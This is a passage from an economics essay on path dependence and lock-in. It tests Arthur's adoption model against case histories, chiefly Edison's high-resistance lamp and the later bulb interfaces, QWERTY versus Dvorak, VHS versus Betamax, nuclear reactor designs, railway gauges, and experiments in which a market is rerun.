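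In 1983 Arthur wrote that the thresholds may move apart as the market grows, and that if they do so fast enough, buyers may never switch. He also pointed out that if learning runs out and both technologies stop improving, the situation gradually comes to resemble constant returns, and the two can coexist. Anyone who applies the theory to a real technology therefore has to ask whether popularity brings benefits and how long they last.

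### When somebody owns the technology

Arthur simplified the model with three assumptions, each of which affects the result: nobody owns A or B, buyers consider only present payoffs, and buyers cannot wait.

An owner can change the outcome by setting prices. Suppose that, in the payoff table, A is free to everyone, and one firm owns B and expects 100 buyers. B's first user gets 4, against 10 from A, so the firm pays that buyer 6 to take B. It pays the second 5.7, the third 5.4, and so on through the twentieth, for a total of 63. From then on B is at least as good as A, whose payoff has stayed at 10 because nobody uses it. The better technology wins, and the firm can charge the remaining 80 buyers for the difference, up to 948 in total, which leaves it a profit of up to 885.

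In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a bad outcome is also an opportunity for profit. If technologies A and B both have owners, both owners can offer discounts, but B, the better technology, creates more total value, so its owner can offer bigger ones. Where nobody owns a technology, Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that users could agree to adopt the better one.

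This is the strongest reply to Arthur's table, but it holds only if the owner can finance the early losses and recover them later. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for the whole market can work well, with firms selling cheaply at first to win the customers whose choices others will follow. But if a firm cannot turn its later advantage into early discounts, technologies that appeal to the first buyers do well and late developers struggle. They also think owners make it harder for newcomers once a market has tipped. For basic techniques that nobody can patent, Arthur's assumption is correct.

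### When buyers look ahead

In Arthur's model, buyers care how many people have already adopted a technology, not how many will adopt it later. Farrell and Klemperer point out that this assumption fits learning by using, because a buyer gets a machine that already has any improvements earlier users brought about. It fits compatibility less well, because people who buy a telephone benefit from everyone who buys one later.

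Suppose, then, that every adopter in the payoff table eventually gets the payoff for the final number of users, and that 100 people know the table. If each expects the others to choose B, all of them choose B and get about 34. If each expects the others to choose A, all of them choose A, because A yields about 20 and choosing B alone yields 4. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that fully informed buyers will not lock themselves into the wrong technology, but knowing the payoffs doesn't tell buyers which choice the others expect.

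Buyers may use past choices to predict what others will choose, which makes an early lead more powerful. After ten people have chosen A, a buyer in Arthur's model, who considers only current payoffs, compares 11 from A with 4 from B. A buyer who expects everyone else to follow the leader compares 20 with 4. In the random-walk model, buyers who think this way would give up their preferred technology at a smaller lead, and the market would lock in sooner.

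Buyers can reason their way out of this trap. The last buyer will follow the rest, so the second-last can safely choose the better technology, and so on back to the first. Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing for two groups of buyers but not for many, because each buyer has to trust the reasoning of everyone who comes later. A very large buyer can have more influence because its choice changes what is worthwhile for everyone else.

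Foresight can also cause people to switch too easily. Suppose that new buyers gain 5 by choosing a new, incompatible technology, and users of the old one lose 8 because nobody joins them any more. The new buyers will choose the new technology, even though the two groups together lose 3. Economists call this excess momentum, and because of it, lock-in is sometimes better than the alternative.

### When buyers can wait

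Under Arthur's reading of the payoff table, the first user of A gets 10 and the hundredth gets 19.9. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why anybody would go first. If everyone can wait, neither technology gets started. Arthur rules this out by assuming that each buyer's old machine breaks down at a fixed time and the buyer must replace it then. Without that assumption, somebody has to reward the early adopters, and a firm that owns the technology has a reason to do so.

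Waiting can block a change that everyone wants. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz in which people choose when to switch but can't control the exact moment. Suppose two firms each get 6 if both stay with an old technology and 8 if both use a new one. A firm that switches alone gets 0 until the other follows, and a firm left behind on the old technology gets 4. If each is equally likely to be first, a firm that delays briefly gains 6 if it would have been first and loses 4 if it would have been second. Each therefore plans to switch slightly later than the other, and neither ever switches. The old technology wins here, but Arthur's buyers can't keep using theirs because their machines have worn out.

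## The light bulb: which features were forced and which were free

Arthur's adoption model takes the features of rival technologies as given. The light bulb is a good case for studying which features could have been different. Few inventions of its time left better records, according to *New Light on Edison's Light*, an *Invention & Technology* magazine article based on the archives of Thomas Edison's laboratory.

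### Kelly's argument

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2009 essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, that the electric incandescent bulb was inevitable but that a bulb with a coil of carbonised bamboo was not. Kelly (2010) made the same argument in *What Technology Wants*, using the example of a tungsten coil in an oval bulb. He compares the general idea to an archetype in biology and each actual design to a species. In his view, the archetype was certain to appear, while the species depended on the inventor's personality, the materials and money available, and luck.

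Kelly's main evidence comes from the historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, who with Bernard Finn listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. He writes that these bulbs differed in the shape of the filament (the thin strip or thread that glows), the material of the wires, the strength of the electricity and the design of the base.

Kelly adds a rough model from the inventor Danny Hillis, with illustrative numbers. Perhaps 10,000 people think of lighting by electricity, 1,000 of them imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, 100 work out the details, ten build a lamp that works, and one persuades the world to adopt it. Kelly concludes that an idea becomes less inevitable as it becomes more specific, and that nobody could have anticipated the final design of the first marketable bulb.

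The 23 inventors are good evidence that somebody would have thought of the light bulb, but weaker evidence that anyone other than Edison would have made it work. Israel, who directs the Edison Papers project at Rutgers University, writes that researchers had been trying for forty years when Edison began in 1878, and that none had made a lamp that lasted in commercial use.

The differences between the 23 bulbs are even weaker evidence. Most of the inventors never had to run thousands of lamps from one supply or pay for the wires, so their designs could vary in ways a commercial lamp could not.

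### Why the filament needed a high resistance

In *The Technical Shaping of Technology* (1995), the engineer Walter Vincenti works out which features of Edison's lamp were open to choice. He starts from Edison's aim of replacing gas lighting. Gas users could turn each burner on and off separately, and one gasworks supplied a whole district. Edison wanted electric lighting to have the same separate control and central supply.

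The electric lights already in use were arc lamps, which were far too bright for a living room. Engineers connected them in series, so the same current passed through every lamp and one switch controlled them all. To control each lamp separately, Edison connected his lamps in parallel, like the rungs of a ladder between two main wires. Every lamp then received the same voltage, and the main wires carried the combined current of all the lamps.

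Two laws then relate a lamp's voltage V, current I, resistance R and power P:

V = I × R and P = V × I

A 100-watt lamp can therefore combine a low voltage with a large current or a high voltage with a small one:

| Lamp resistance | Voltage | Current | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm | 10 volts | 10 amperes | 100 watts |
| 100 ohms | 100 volts | 1 ampere | 100 watts |

A 1-ohm lamp drawing 10 amps and a 100-ohm lamp drawing 1 amp both use 100 watts, and they are equally bright if the same share of that power becomes light. But the wires that supply them also have some resistance, r, and waste I² × r watts as heat, where I is the current. The waste is 100r watts for the 1-ohm lamp and r watts for the 100-ohm lamp. To waste only 5 watts, the wires can have a resistance of at most 0.05 ohms for the 1-ohm lamp and 5 ohms for the 100-ohm lamp. A wire of the same length needs a hundred times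 the cross-sectional area to have a hundredth of the resistance, so the 1-ohm lamp needs a hundred times as much copper.

If the lamp is 100 metres from the dynamo, it needs 200 metres of wire, out and back. The 100-ohm lamp needs about 1.2 kilograms of copper and the 1-ohm lamp about 122 kilograms. A thousand 100-ohm lamps need about 1.2 tonnes, and a thousand 1-ohm lamps about 122 tonnes.

Edison's early lamps used about 110 watts at 11 volts and had a resistance of 1.1 ohms, according to Howell and Schroeder's *History of the Incandescent Lamp* (1927). His new system ran at 110 volts, so a lamp of the same power needed a resistance of 110 ohms. Vincenti reports that Edison and an associate estimated the copper needed for low-resistance lamps and found that it would price the system out of the market. Joseph Swan's 1878 lamp glowed, but its low resistance required larger conductors, which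 made it unsuitable for commercial use, according to *Light Bulb*, a history of the invention.

Edison knew what resistance he needed well before he had a filament that provided it. Rutgers University's *Conceiving the System* dates to November 1877 his view that high-resistance lamps suited parallel circuits. A year later his assistant Charles Batchelor wrote that a rival's design would need "enormous large conductors". The successful carbon filament came in October 1879. Israel describes Edison as virtually alone in understanding how to distribute electricity economically, but the British inventor St George Lane-Fox may have understood it too. Lane-Fox filed a specification for a high-resistance lamp in October 1878, four days after Edison signed his first application for a lighting patent.

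The parallel circuit also determined what the dynamo had to do. If switching off one lamp changed the voltage, the lamps in other rooms would brighten or dim. Edison therefore needed a dynamo that kept its voltage constant while the current varied, whereas the dynamos for arc lamps kept the current constant. Vincenti thinks Edison's dynamo was at least as difficult to develop as the lamp.

Edison could also have controlled lamps separately by keeping them in series and putting a bypass around each one, and he seems to have considered this. But the full current would then have flowed through the wires at all times, so the wires would have wasted as much power with one lamp lit as with a whole street lit.

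### What the copper argument leaves open

In Vincenti's account, the high resistance of Edison's lamp followed from physics, the price of copper and Edison's two aims together. Physics alone did not require it, since Ohm's law also applied to arc lamps, which had a low resistance and worked well. Vincenti thinks any engineer would have wanted separate control, even if gas lighting had never existed, because people in homes and offices need it.

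The aim of supplying a whole district was more of a choice, and the argument for high-resistance lamps depends heavily on it. A longer wire must be thicker to waste the same power, so the copper each lamp needs grows with the square of the distance. At 10 metres from the dynamo, a 1-ohm lamp needs only 1.2 kilograms of copper, as much as a 100-ohm lamp needs at 100 metres. Edison's first commercial installation, in 1880, was on the steamship *Columbia*, which had 115 lamps and its own dynamos. A customer like this could have managed with lamps of much lower resistance. High resistance was a pressing need only for a central station, and Edison opened his first in New York in September 1882.

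The argument also doesn't determine an exact figure. A 200-volt supply with 400-ohm lamps would have needed a quarter of the copper that a 100-volt supply needs. But a higher-resistance filament has to be longer or thinner, and thin filaments broke. The available materials therefore set an upper limit. Edison had some freedom below it and settled on about 110 volts.

Even so, the argument undermines Kelly's rule that specific features are less inevitable than general ones. Kelly includes the strength of the electricity among the details that varied between inventors, but anyone who set out to light a city with direct current in 1880 would have needed a small current and a high-resistance lamp. An engineer who knew the two laws could have worked this out before the lamp existed.

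A better rule is to ask what would go wrong if a feature were different. Kelly's own chapter has an example that fits this rule better than his. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo, whose ancestors invented the blowgun separately, both hold it with two hands near the mouth and move the far end in small circles. A long pipe is more accurate but harder to hold still, so the hunter keeps it moving and blows as the tip crosses the target. The stance is very specific, yet both peoples arrived at it because they had the same physical problem.

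### One property, many materials

Carbonised bamboo, by contrast, was optional. Edison began with platinum, which was expensive and had too low a resistance unless he used a long, thin, fragile spiral. He turned to carbon in October 1879, once his vacuum pumps could remove enough air to stop it burning. According to Israel, a carbonised cotton thread with a resistance of about 100 ohms glowed for 14½ hours. Howell and Schroeder say nearly two days, but Invention & Technology reports that the laboratory's records don't mention such a lamp. Within weeks Edison's staff preferred carbonised cardboard, and by 1881 they had a commercial filament of bamboo.

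Later makers changed the material repeatedly. Howell and Schroeder give the efficiency of several lamps in lumens, a measure of light, per watt:

| Filament | Date | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Early carbon | 1881 | 1.68 |
| Improved carbon | 1906 | 3.4 |
| Carbon heated in an electric furnace | 1905–1918 | 4.25 |
| Osmium | about 1899–1906 | 5.9 |
| Tantalum | 1906–1913 | 4.8 |

The resistance stayed high throughout these changes. A 50-watt carbon filament was about nine inches long and four thousandths of an inch thick. The 44-watt tantalum filament was about twenty inches long and less than half as thick. At 110 volts, the carbon filament must have had a resistance of 242 ohms and the tantalum one 275. Tantalum conducts electricity about ten times as well as the carbon did, so the filament makers compensated by drawing it into a longer, finer wire.

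Howell and Schroeder say the patent Edison received in January 1880 covered a combination of four elements: a high-resistance carbon filament, an all-glass chamber, a high vacuum, and platinum wires through the glass. They call this a combination of old elements that produced a new thing, which is close to Arthur's account of invention. They list the high resistance, the glass and the vacuum among the features that lamps in 1927 still shared with Edison's, but not the carbon or the platinum. Even the vacuum was replaceable, because some lamps by then contained an inert gas, which also keeps oxygen away from the filament.

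The choice of filament material was free only within narrow limits, because a filament has to glow for hundreds of hours without melting or evaporating, and very few substances can. Platinum melts about a hundred degrees below the temperature at which carbon lamps ran. In the 1890s, after the courts upheld Edison's patent, Westinghouse hired the Russian inventor Alexandre de Lodyguine to develop a lamp that would not infringe it. He spent two years trying coatings of tungsten, osmium and other metals on cores of platinum or carbon, without success.

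Tungsten is therefore a weaker example for Kelly than bamboo was. It has the highest melting point of any metal, about 3,400 °C, and is plentiful, unlike osmium, which Welsbach's backers searched for as far away as the Canadian Northwest. After tungsten lamps arrived in 1907, makers gave up tantalum by 1913 and furnace-heated carbon by 1918. The properties of the elements had much more influence on which material makers ended up with than on which came first, which depended on what inventors happened to try and could make at the time.

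### The base as the opposite case

The base of a bulb, which fits into the socket, shows how a feature can start out free and become fixed. This argument relies on how sockets work, not on the history of lamp bases.

A base has to hold the bulb steady, connect it to the two supply wires, keep those connections apart, and let people change the bulb without touching a live part. A screw thread can do this, and so can a pair of pins or a collar that the user pushes in and twists. One of them might be slightly cheaper or more convenient, but the differences are far smaller than the hundredfold difference in copper. Before anyone has installed a socket, a maker can choose almost any of these shapes.

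Once people have installed sockets, a bulb with a different base won't fit. Suppose a new base would make each bulb 10 cents cheaper, each socket uses one bulb a year, and replacing a socket costs $5. A householder who replaced the sockets would take 50 years to recover the cost. Bulb makers will therefore keep making the old base because it fits their customers' sockets, and builders will keep installing the old socket because shops sell bulbs that fit it. Each new socket makes the old base more valuable, just as each new user makes a technology more valuable in Arthur's adoption model.

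A better filament in the old base has none of these problems. The maker can change the filament without asking anyone, and the customer notices only that the new bulb is brighter or lasts longer.

Physics and human needs determine what the filament and the base must do, but each can do it in more than one way. They differ in how many people must act together to change them. One manufacturer can replace a filament material, but changing the base requires manufacturers, builders and householders to switch at roughly the same time.

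### Why interfaces last longer than the parts behind them

An interface is where two parts must fit each other, and it includes every condition that one part relies on the other to meet. Vincenti similarly observes that in systems generally, the output of one component is often the input of another, so engineers must design them to work together. Engineers can freely replace a component as long as the new one meets the same conditions. The interface is hard to change when many parts with different owners depend on it.

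The supply voltage is an interface of the lamp for which the historical evidence is good. Edison could have chosen a somewhat different voltage in 1879, but later inventors had to adapt their filaments to his choice, as Howell and Schroeder describe. Osmium had such a low resistance that lamp makers at first sold only low-voltage osmium lamps, and customers had to connect two or more in series across the 110-volt supply. The first furnace-heated carbon lamps for 110 volts contained two filaments in series. Bamboo grows in sections, and the distance between the joints was too short for the longer filaments makers wanted by the 1890s, so they switched to threads of dissolved cellulose, which they could make to any length.

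Edison's choice of voltage is a modest example of Arthur's suggestion that a different order of events would have led to different later technologies. The voltage outlasted the filament Edison chose it for, and it influenced the length, thickness and number of the filaments that followed. Inventors could still use any of the new materials, but they had to do some extra work to make them fit.

Some conditions at an interface become apparent only when a new part fails to meet them. Tantalum lamps suited 110 volts and lasted well on direct current, but their filaments crystallised and soon failed on alternating current. By then only a few cities had direct current, so the market was small.

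An interface can remain in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. In 1879, 110 volts was a sensible choice, but Vincenti thinks that without the power industry's huge investment and engineers' habits of mind, an engineer designing an electrical system from scratch today might well produce something different and better.

### How adapters loosen the rule

An adapter fits an old interface on one side and a new one on the other. Suppose a shop sells a 50-cent adapter that screws into the old bulb socket and accepts the new base. The householder recovers the cost in five years instead of 50, and can try the new bulb in one room without changing the others. Bulb makers can sell the new base before anybody has installed a socket for it. People no longer have to switch at the same time, which was the main obstacle.

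Edison used the same strategy against gas. According to Rutgers University, in 1878 he planned to run electric wires through the gas pipes already in buildings and put his lamps in converted gas fixtures. Customers would have switched to electric light while keeping much of their gas equipment.

A transformer, which changes the voltage of an alternating current, can act as an adapter between the supply and the lamp. Suppose the mains run at 1,000 volts and a transformer near the lamp reduces this to 10. The 100-watt, 1-ohm lamp still draws 10 amperes from the transformer, but the mains carry only a tenth of an ampere for it. Ignoring losses in the transformer and the short wires after it, the mains need a hundredth of the copper that the 100-ohm lamp needed at 100 volts for the same loss. The transformer therefore makes the low-resistance lamp practical, though it was far too expensive to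 supply without one. Vincenti writes that Edison might well have used transformers if they had been available, and that practical low-resistance incandescent lamps now exist.

An adapter can therefore remove a constraint that seemed to come from physics, as well as one that came from earlier purchases. Ohm's law still applied, but the lamp had needed a high resistance only while it had to run at the mains voltage.

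Adapters cost money, waste some power and can fail. They also cannot supply anything the old interface does not carry. For example, a socket with only two contacts has no separate wire for control signals, so the designer of a lamp that needs one has to send the signal another way or replace the wiring. Adapters also let old sockets work with new bulbs, which gives householders less reason to replace the sockets. The old interface may therefore last longer, even though it restricts designers less.

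## Whether inferior technologies have won and stayed

A bulb socket that outlasts the reasons for its shape does little harm if other shapes would have worked about as well. Lock-in matters much more if it keeps people using something worse. Writers often confuse the claim that old choices persist with the claim that inferior ones do. "Typing Errors" (1996), a *Reason* magazine article critical of the whole idea of lock-in, distinguishes the two. Hardly anyone doubts that the past influences the future. The far more dramatic claim is that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them, which would mean that markets cannot be trusted to correct their mistakes. Testing that claim on a real technology requires knowing whether a better rival existed, whether people knew it at the time, and what switching would have cost.

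### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, who used the puddle example and the discount argument against Arthur, sort cases by how much harm an early choice did and whether anyone could have avoided it.

- **First degree:** the choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
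- **Second degree:** an alternative turns out to be better, but nobody could have known that when they chose, and changing is now costly.
- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have known, that an alternative was better, and had a way of getting it that was worth the cost, but they did not take it.

The contest between the video formats VHS and Betamax could illustrate any of three cases. If the formats were equally good, VHS won by a harmless accident. If Betamax later improved in ways that early buyers could not foresee, choosing VHS was an honest mistake. If most early buyers preferred Betamax, and each chose VHS only because they did not realise that the others agreed, the market failed.

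Liebowitz and Margolis think only third-degree cases would conflict with standard economics. They take their test from the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that an outcome is inefficient only if somebody could feasibly remedy it. The cost of organising a change counts like any other cost, so if a switch worth 100 would cost 120 to arrange, staying put is efficient. They also expect third-degree cases to be rare, because anybody who sees the gain from a change can profit by bringing it about.

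### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answers that path dependence has nothing to do with efficiency as such. An outcome that depends on past events can be good, bad or indifferent. He uses "lock-in" to mean only that a process has reached a state it cannot leave without an outside shock. He says he was surprised that critics treated his attempt to bring history into economics as an attack on markets.

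David's surprise is a little hard to believe. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) concluded that competition drove the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". It also repeated a claim that typists could recover the cost of changing keyboards within ten days, which, if true, would have made QWERTY a third-degree case. Puffert, who was David's research assistant at the time, considers the "wrong system" remark a minor part of the argument, but the critics had good reason to take it up.

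David's objection to the third degree itself is stronger. By definition, everybody would gain by leaving a third-degree lock-in, even after paying all the costs of leaving. Sensible people would therefore leave, so David expects such cases to be "as scarce as hens' teeth". If the definition almost guarantees that nobody will find one, failing to find one is weak evidence of how much harm early choices do.

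David also counts the cost of correcting a mistake as part of the harm. Suppose two standards cost the same to adopt, and people choose the one that later proves worse. If keeping it would cost them 80 over its lifetime and switching would cost 100, they keep it and lose 80. If keeping it would cost them 120, they switch and lose 100. Liebowitz and Margolis would find nothing inefficient in either case, because people did the best they could in their circumstances. David would count the 80 or the 100 as a loss caused by the original choice. His example is the computer code that was at risk of failing in the year 2000. Programmers might have avoided the problem easily when they wrote the code, and the work of repairing it counted as productive investment.

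The critics' test is the right one for deciding whether to abandon a standard now, but David's accounting is better for judging whether the outcome of the original contest mattered and how careful people should be before they settle on the next standard.

### QWERTY

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it by the end of 1872 because the typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, kept jamming. According to David, the layout's position was weak at first. Remington sold the typewriter for $125, nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and had probably put no more than about 5,000 into American use by 1880. Rival typewriters without typebars soon appeared, some with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, contained the letters for over 70 per cent of English words.

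David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which people developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

The economist Neil Kay has since shown that the layout was no accident. The typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring ones were the likeliest to jam. With 26 letters and 44 typebars, some letters had to be neighbours. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars occur together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. They do so 146 times with QWERTY, or about once every thousand words, and 5,599 times with the alphabetical layout,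 or about once every 26 words. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay (2013) gives a count of 2,358 for the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1936, which its supporters consider faster than QWERTY.

In 2011 Kay called these results strong support for David and Arthur, because QWERTY was a near-perfect solution to a temporary problem. By 2013 he had drawn the opposite conclusion from them, arguing in *Research Policy* that QWERTY was a product of deliberate design and not an accident of history. The journal also published comments from both sides. Stephen Margolis suggested testing the French and German versions of the keyboard. Kay did so in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) and found that their designers had adapted each to avoid jams in its own language.

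Arthur replied that QWERTY was only a rallying point for a larger issue. *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to him and David, quotes his version of the correct question, "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes." That is a fair statement of the general problem, but Arthur also concedes by it that QWERTY, the most famous example, may not settle the question.

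Kay's earlier reading fits his evidence better. His counts explain why Sholes chose the layout, but not why it beat the Ideal keyboard on machines without typebars or why it survived once jamming stopped being a problem. QWERTY therefore looks like the kind of case that Arthur, in 1983, thought was most common, in which a sensible choice persists after the reasons for it are gone.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, credit Sholes with a trade secret. They read about 600 letters and documents from the collection of his partner, James Densmore, and found only a few minor references to keyboard design, which they take as a sign of secrecy. The lack of references is equally consistent with the partners regarding the layout as one small fix among many. In November 1872, Densmore wrote that the change of keyboard made "little or no difference", although he had to "unlearn as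 well as learn". He may have been the first person to have trouble switching keyboards, and he was getting used to the new one by the end of the letter.

### How much better another keyboard would be

The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard is weaker than David believed in 1985. The claim that retraining paid for itself in ten days came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s. Galbraith and Kay report that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who held the patent, ran the Navy's 1944 study and wrote it up. In the General Services Administration study *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956), Earl Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout and gave ten others the same instruction on the standard one. The retrained typists were less accurate, and Strong advised the government not to switch. Twenty typists is a small sample, but the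 comparison group makes this a better test than the Navy's.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the trials and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite found Dvorak typists 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster. Kay objected in 2011 that an advantage of this size would normally help a product beat its rivals unless something prevented it. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics whom Puffert consulted, put QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10 per cent. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY may have no disadvantage, because it makes typists alternate hands more often on common letter sequences. They checked only ten pairs and five triplets of letters, so their evidence is suggestive at most.

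Even if the higher estimates are right, an existing typist has little reason to switch. Suppose retraining takes 60 hours and raises speed by 5 per cent. Someone who types for two hours a day would save less than six minutes a day and need about 630 working days to recover the time. Someone who types for eight hours a day would need about 160. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and would gain from the first day, but only if the keyboards they use later have the same layout. Time magazine reported that Remington, Royal and Underwood had built machines with Dvorak's layout but were reluctant to put them on general sale because millions of typists already knew the old one. A later issue put total sales at only 1,000.

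Computers removed the hardware obstacle to changing keyboard layouts. David mentions that in 1985 the Apple IIc already had a switch for changing to Dvorak's layout, and he doubted that many people would use it. Today almost any computer user can rearrange the keys with software, and hardly anyone does. Galbraith and Kay regard this as proof that QWERTY's survival has nothing to do with lock-in. It is good evidence that most people would gain little by switching, but they would still have to relearn how to type, and Arthur's definition of lock-in requires only that small advantages no longer change what people choose.

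The economist Brad DeLong argued in 2005 that the uncertainty itself counts against the market, because after a century nobody had bothered to find out which keyboard layout is best. His argument is weaker if the difference is only a few per cent and few people would retrain to get it, because a large study might then cost more than its results could save.

A keyboard slightly better than QWERTY probably existed by the 1890s, though nobody had measured it properly, and retraining would have offset most of the gain. History did affect the outcome, but the loss was modest. Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger, accepts the critics' case against Dvorak but points out that it does not refute path dependence. The critics showed that QWERTY is not terrible, but it could still have won because of its history.

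### Betamax and VHS

Arthur suggested in 1990 that if Betamax was technically superior, the market had not chosen the best outcome. Of his examples, this is the one critics have challenged most successfully. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975, and its rival JVC offered VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis describe how engineers from the companies compared the machines in April 1976 and found them so alike that the Sony team thought JVC had copied theirs. The main difference was cassette size. Sony wanted a cassette no bigger than a paperback, which held an hour of tape, while JVC wanted room for a two-hour film.

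Running tape more slowly extends the recording time but worsens the picture, so VHS, which had more tape, could always offer a better combination of the two. When Betamax reached two hours, VHS went to four, and when Betamax reached five, VHS went to eight. *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, rated the VHS picture better twice and the Betamax picture better once, and found no difference in a fourth review. Prices were also nearly identical. In 1977 RCA, an American electronics company, advertised its VHS machine at $1,000, and Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996.

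Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold Betamax within months of RCA's launch. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. If a small early lead were enough to lock in a market, Betamax should have won.

Increasing returns still affected how the contest ended. Puffert summarises research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors joined the VHS side partly because they saw others doing so. Arthur had thought rental shops were the decisive influence because they stocked more films in the more common format. The researchers confirmed this effect but found that it came late, when VHS was already well ahead. In their view, it explains why Sony eventually gave up instead of keeping a minority share. They attribute VHS's early lead to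 JVC's recruiting of strong partners, the rapid building of factories and the longer tape.

Liebowitz and Margolis add that VHS won separately in America, Europe and Japan. This makes luck among buyers an unlikely explanation. But the three contests were not independent, because the same companies competed in all of them with the same machines, so a different decision at Sony about the cassette might still have changed the outcome everywhere.

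VHS was at least as good as Betamax for people who wanted to record films and football matches. Betamax owners were the ones who paid to switch, because their tapes did not fit the VHS machines that everyone else was buying.

### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary water to cool the reactor and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Puffert summarises the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 argument that this design became dominant for temporary reasons. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and during the Cold War the American government was in a hurry to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear power. Experience with the design then made it the rational choice for each new station. Cowan thought there were sound scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much.

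A small calculation shows why buyers would not have switched even if he is right. Suppose the first light-water reactor costs 100, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 per cent. The sixty-fourth then costs 53. A rival that starts at 80 and improves at the same rate would be cheaper for the same number built, but the next buyer compares 80 with 53. The rival would not fall below 53 until about its sixteenth unit, and no single power company has a reason to pay for the first fifteen.

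Nobody can check whether a better technology lost, because nobody has developed the alternatives as much as the winner. Liebowitz and Margolis call claims that one did "hypothetical path dependence" and complain that no evidence could prove or refute them. They have in mind the claim that electric cars would now be superior if makers had worked on batteries since 1900. The complaint is justified when someone asserts that the lost alternative was better, but for the same lack of evidence, the critics cannot assert that the market chose well. In the case of nuclear reactors, both the designs and buyers' knowledge depended on which reactors people had built.

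Canada developed heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, so a government willing to bear the early costs could avoid the lock-in. But at the time of the decisive choices, nobody knew which design would be best after decades of work, so the light-water reactor is at most a second-degree case.

### Railway gauges and coal wagons

George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others, with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert reports that his rivals for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, much of the world might now use a wider gauge. Engineers today would choose a wider gauge if they were starting afresh, but they don't think the gain would justify converting existing lines.

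The mixture of railway gauges did more harm than the width of any one. Six were in wide use in North America by the 1870s. Some engineers chose broad track in the late 1830s to fit more powerful locomotives, and others chose narrow track from the 1860s because it could follow sharper curves through mountains. Most early builders were thinking of local traffic and did not foresee that their lines would connect. Each later line copied its neighbours, so the first gauge in a region spread until it met a different one at a border. Spain's gauge still differs from France's, and Spain has not converted because of the estimated cost of $5 billion.

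Puffert attributes this waste to a lack of foresight rather than market failure, and his evidence supports him. Railway gauges are probably the clearest case in which a contingent early choice had large, lasting effects, but they don't show that people knowingly passed up a profitable improvement.

British coal wagons may be an example of an inferior technology that stayed in use. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915, but the railways kept them until after the Second World War. The wagons suited the early nineteenth-century pits and sidings they were built for. Puffert describes a dispute between the historians Van Vleck and Scott about whether they still made sense a century later. Van Vleck argued that small loads saved customers the cost of storing coal and carting it by road. Scott replied that few customers benefited, and estimated that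 larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent a year.

The railways could not capture that return. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Savings would also have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. People knew of a better alternative, the difference was large enough to matter, and on Scott's figures the alternative was worth adopting. Whether this counts as a third-degree case depends on the cost of changing the law, which Scott did not estimate.

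### Experiments that rerun a market

Nobody can rerun the 1890s to see whether QWERTY would win again, but experimenters can start the same small market several times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with music in a 2006 study in *Science*. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other eight also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

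Every group was offered the same songs, but showing download counts made popular songs more popular and led to different hits in different groups. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. The researchers used a song's popularity in the group without counts as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. One song that ranked 26th by this measure came first in one of the other groups and 40th in another.

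The song-download experiment is direct evidence that early random differences can grow when people see each other's choices. It fits Arthur's model best where the rivals are nearly equal. But a song does not become more useful to a listener because others have downloaded it, and listeners can freely switch to another. The study is therefore better evidence of unpredictability than of lock-in. Salganik and Watts tested persistence in a follow-up by reversing the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many of the songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, but the very best songs gradually recovered.

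The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested lock-in more directly, in laboratory markets where players chose repeatedly between a better and a worse platform. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein 2009) quotes their summary that in sixty runs the players never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Klein takes this as further evidence that lock-in effects have no economic significance.

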